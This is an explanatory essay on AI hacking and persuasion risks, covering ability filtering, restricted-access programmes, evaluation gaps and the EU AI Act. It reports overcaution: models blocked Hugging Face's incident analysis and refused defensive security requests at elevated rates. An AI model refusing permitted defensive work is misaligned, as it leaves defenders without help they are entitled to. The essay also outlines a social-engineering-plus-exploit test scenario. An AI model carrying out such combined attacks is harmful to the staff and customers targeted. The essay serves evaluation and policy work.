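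Building a capable model that lacks hacking skill would probably be hard. The Firefox tests of Claude Opus 5 showed that a model can get much better at writing exploits without deliberate training in cybersecurity. If hacking skill is largely a by-product of general improvement, as AISI has suggested, a developer could filter out every document about hacking and still end up with a model that can work out how to hack.

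Leaving out deliberate training might still help somewhat, since Opus 5 wrote fewer working exploits than Mythos 5. But the models may differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show how much leaving out that training would reduce a model's skill.

Persuasion looks even harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They don't discuss persuasion, but people try to persuade each other in almost every kind of writing, so a developer would have no obvious set of documents to leave out. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive strategy was to provide many facts, and a model that couldn't do that would be of little use as an assistant.

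### Restricting who can use an ability

If a developer can't cleanly remove an ability from a model, it can restrict who uses that ability. Guru and colleagues explain that automatic safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models block plainly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. The Cyber Verification Program handles riskier requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender, so that defensive security workers can continue to use the models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the hacking ability of its most capable model before releasing the model more widely.

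Anthropic also divides whole products this way, offering Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. OpenAI's trusted access programme similarly reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified defenders.

These restrictions deny the attacker who wants the customer records help with the exploit, but not with the email. They narrow the general model for that person without anyone having to train a narrower one. None of the programmes covers persuasion, and it is hard to see how one could, because the provider would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted help writing to a colleague.

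An attacker can also steal an account, and a verified one would be worth more than an ordinary one. Removing an ability would offer better protection against theft. A provider could use GRAM to serve ordinary customers a version with the cybersecurity module switched off, so a thief with an ordinary customer's key would get a model that lacked the knowledge instead of one that refused to use it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest giving filtered models access to databases of sensitive knowledge only when they are working for trusted users.

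*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions give defenders time but argues that the ability has already spread. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks and completed AISI's simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. The best open-weight models were only months behind. A delay of a few months is much more valuable if most defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers get something comparable.

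#### The cost to defenders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders and attackers use many of the same methods, including automated searches for software flaws. A filter can't determine from malicious code alone whether an attacker or a victim sent it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem and cites a recent attack on Hugging Face. When the company investigated, commercial models blocked its analysis of the evidence, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that attackers can use just as freely. Running the model on its own computers also kept the data and stolen credentials in-house.

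One case doesn't show how common the problem is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also cites an experiment that used 2,390 tasks from a student cyber-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, including 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. These figures come from a single benchmark and may not reflect how often models refuse real security teams.

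Identity checks are a sensible response because they show who is making a request, which is information the filter lacks. But they favour organisations with the time and staff to apply for verification before anything goes wrong. A charity that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night probably won't have a verified account.

### Would evaluations detect the combination?

Developers need tests to show whether any of these remedies has worked, and the usual tests measure hacking and persuasion separately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the two as different dimensions of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested hacking with short challenges and 32 simulated environments in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws. They tested persuasion by measuring how far one model could shift another's opinions in conversation.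 They also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced these shifts by up to 62%. This training might protect an AI agent that an attacker tries to manipulate, but not a human employee.

The framework also has a category for collusion, in which several agents use social engineering and impersonation to get money or sensitive information illegally. This is its closest category to a combined risk, but it covers groups of agents and doesn't mention exploiting software. Google DeepMind's framework also keeps the two risks separate.

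Scoring hacking and deception separately can miss the risk from a model that is moderately good at both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator flags any model that succeeds at more than 60% of either kind of task, and that success at one is independent of success at the other. The evaluator would flag a model that succeeds at 90% of hacking tasks and 10% of deception tasks, even though that model would complete only 9% of attacks that require both. It would not flag a model that succeeds at half of each, which would complete 25% of those attacks.

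The evaluator could multiply the two scores, but that would still miss any benefit from using one record for both jobs. To measure this benefit, a tester could build a mock company whose customer records sit behind a software flaw that only someone with an employee's password can reach. Volunteers would play the staff, having agreed to a test at some point in the following weeks without knowing when. The same agent, with the same tools and budget, would attempt three tasks:

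- get a password from a member of staff
- start with a working password and exploit the flaw
- start with neither and obtain the records

If the agent succeeds at each of the first two tasks half the time, it should complete the third, which combines them, about 25% of the time. A higher rate would suggest that what it learns in one step helps with the other, or that it has found another route. A lower rate would suggest that it loses information between steps or that staff become suspicious. The test could also show whether a remedy works. For instance, an agent with its cybersecurity module turned off might fail to reach the records, or it might persuade a second employee to send them.

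The tester would need many volunteers, because a modest benefit from combining the skills would be hard to detect without several hundred attempts. With 100 attempts at the third task and a true success rate of 25%, the measured rate could easily fall between about 17% and 33%.

### Breadth in European law

The European Union already has rules that apply to AI models based on their breadth. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

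Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model therefore falls under the general-purpose rules because of its breadth, but how strict those rules are depends mostly on how much computing power was used to train it.

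A dangerous specialised model could fall outside the general-purpose category. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training took a great deal of computing power. Most specialised hacking models would be harder to exclude, because they start as language models and keep much of their general ability. But the guidelines generally give a company that further trains someone else's model the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power, and training a model to write better exploits could take far less.

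Aguirre objected in March 2025, before the duties applied, that the Act does not treat artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk and that enforcement against American companies is weak. For misuse, the more relevant gap is that the EU's voluntary code of practice lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate risks, as the companies' own frameworks do. Under the code, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should assess these and two other specified risks. They should also look for other systemic risks, so they could test the two skills together.
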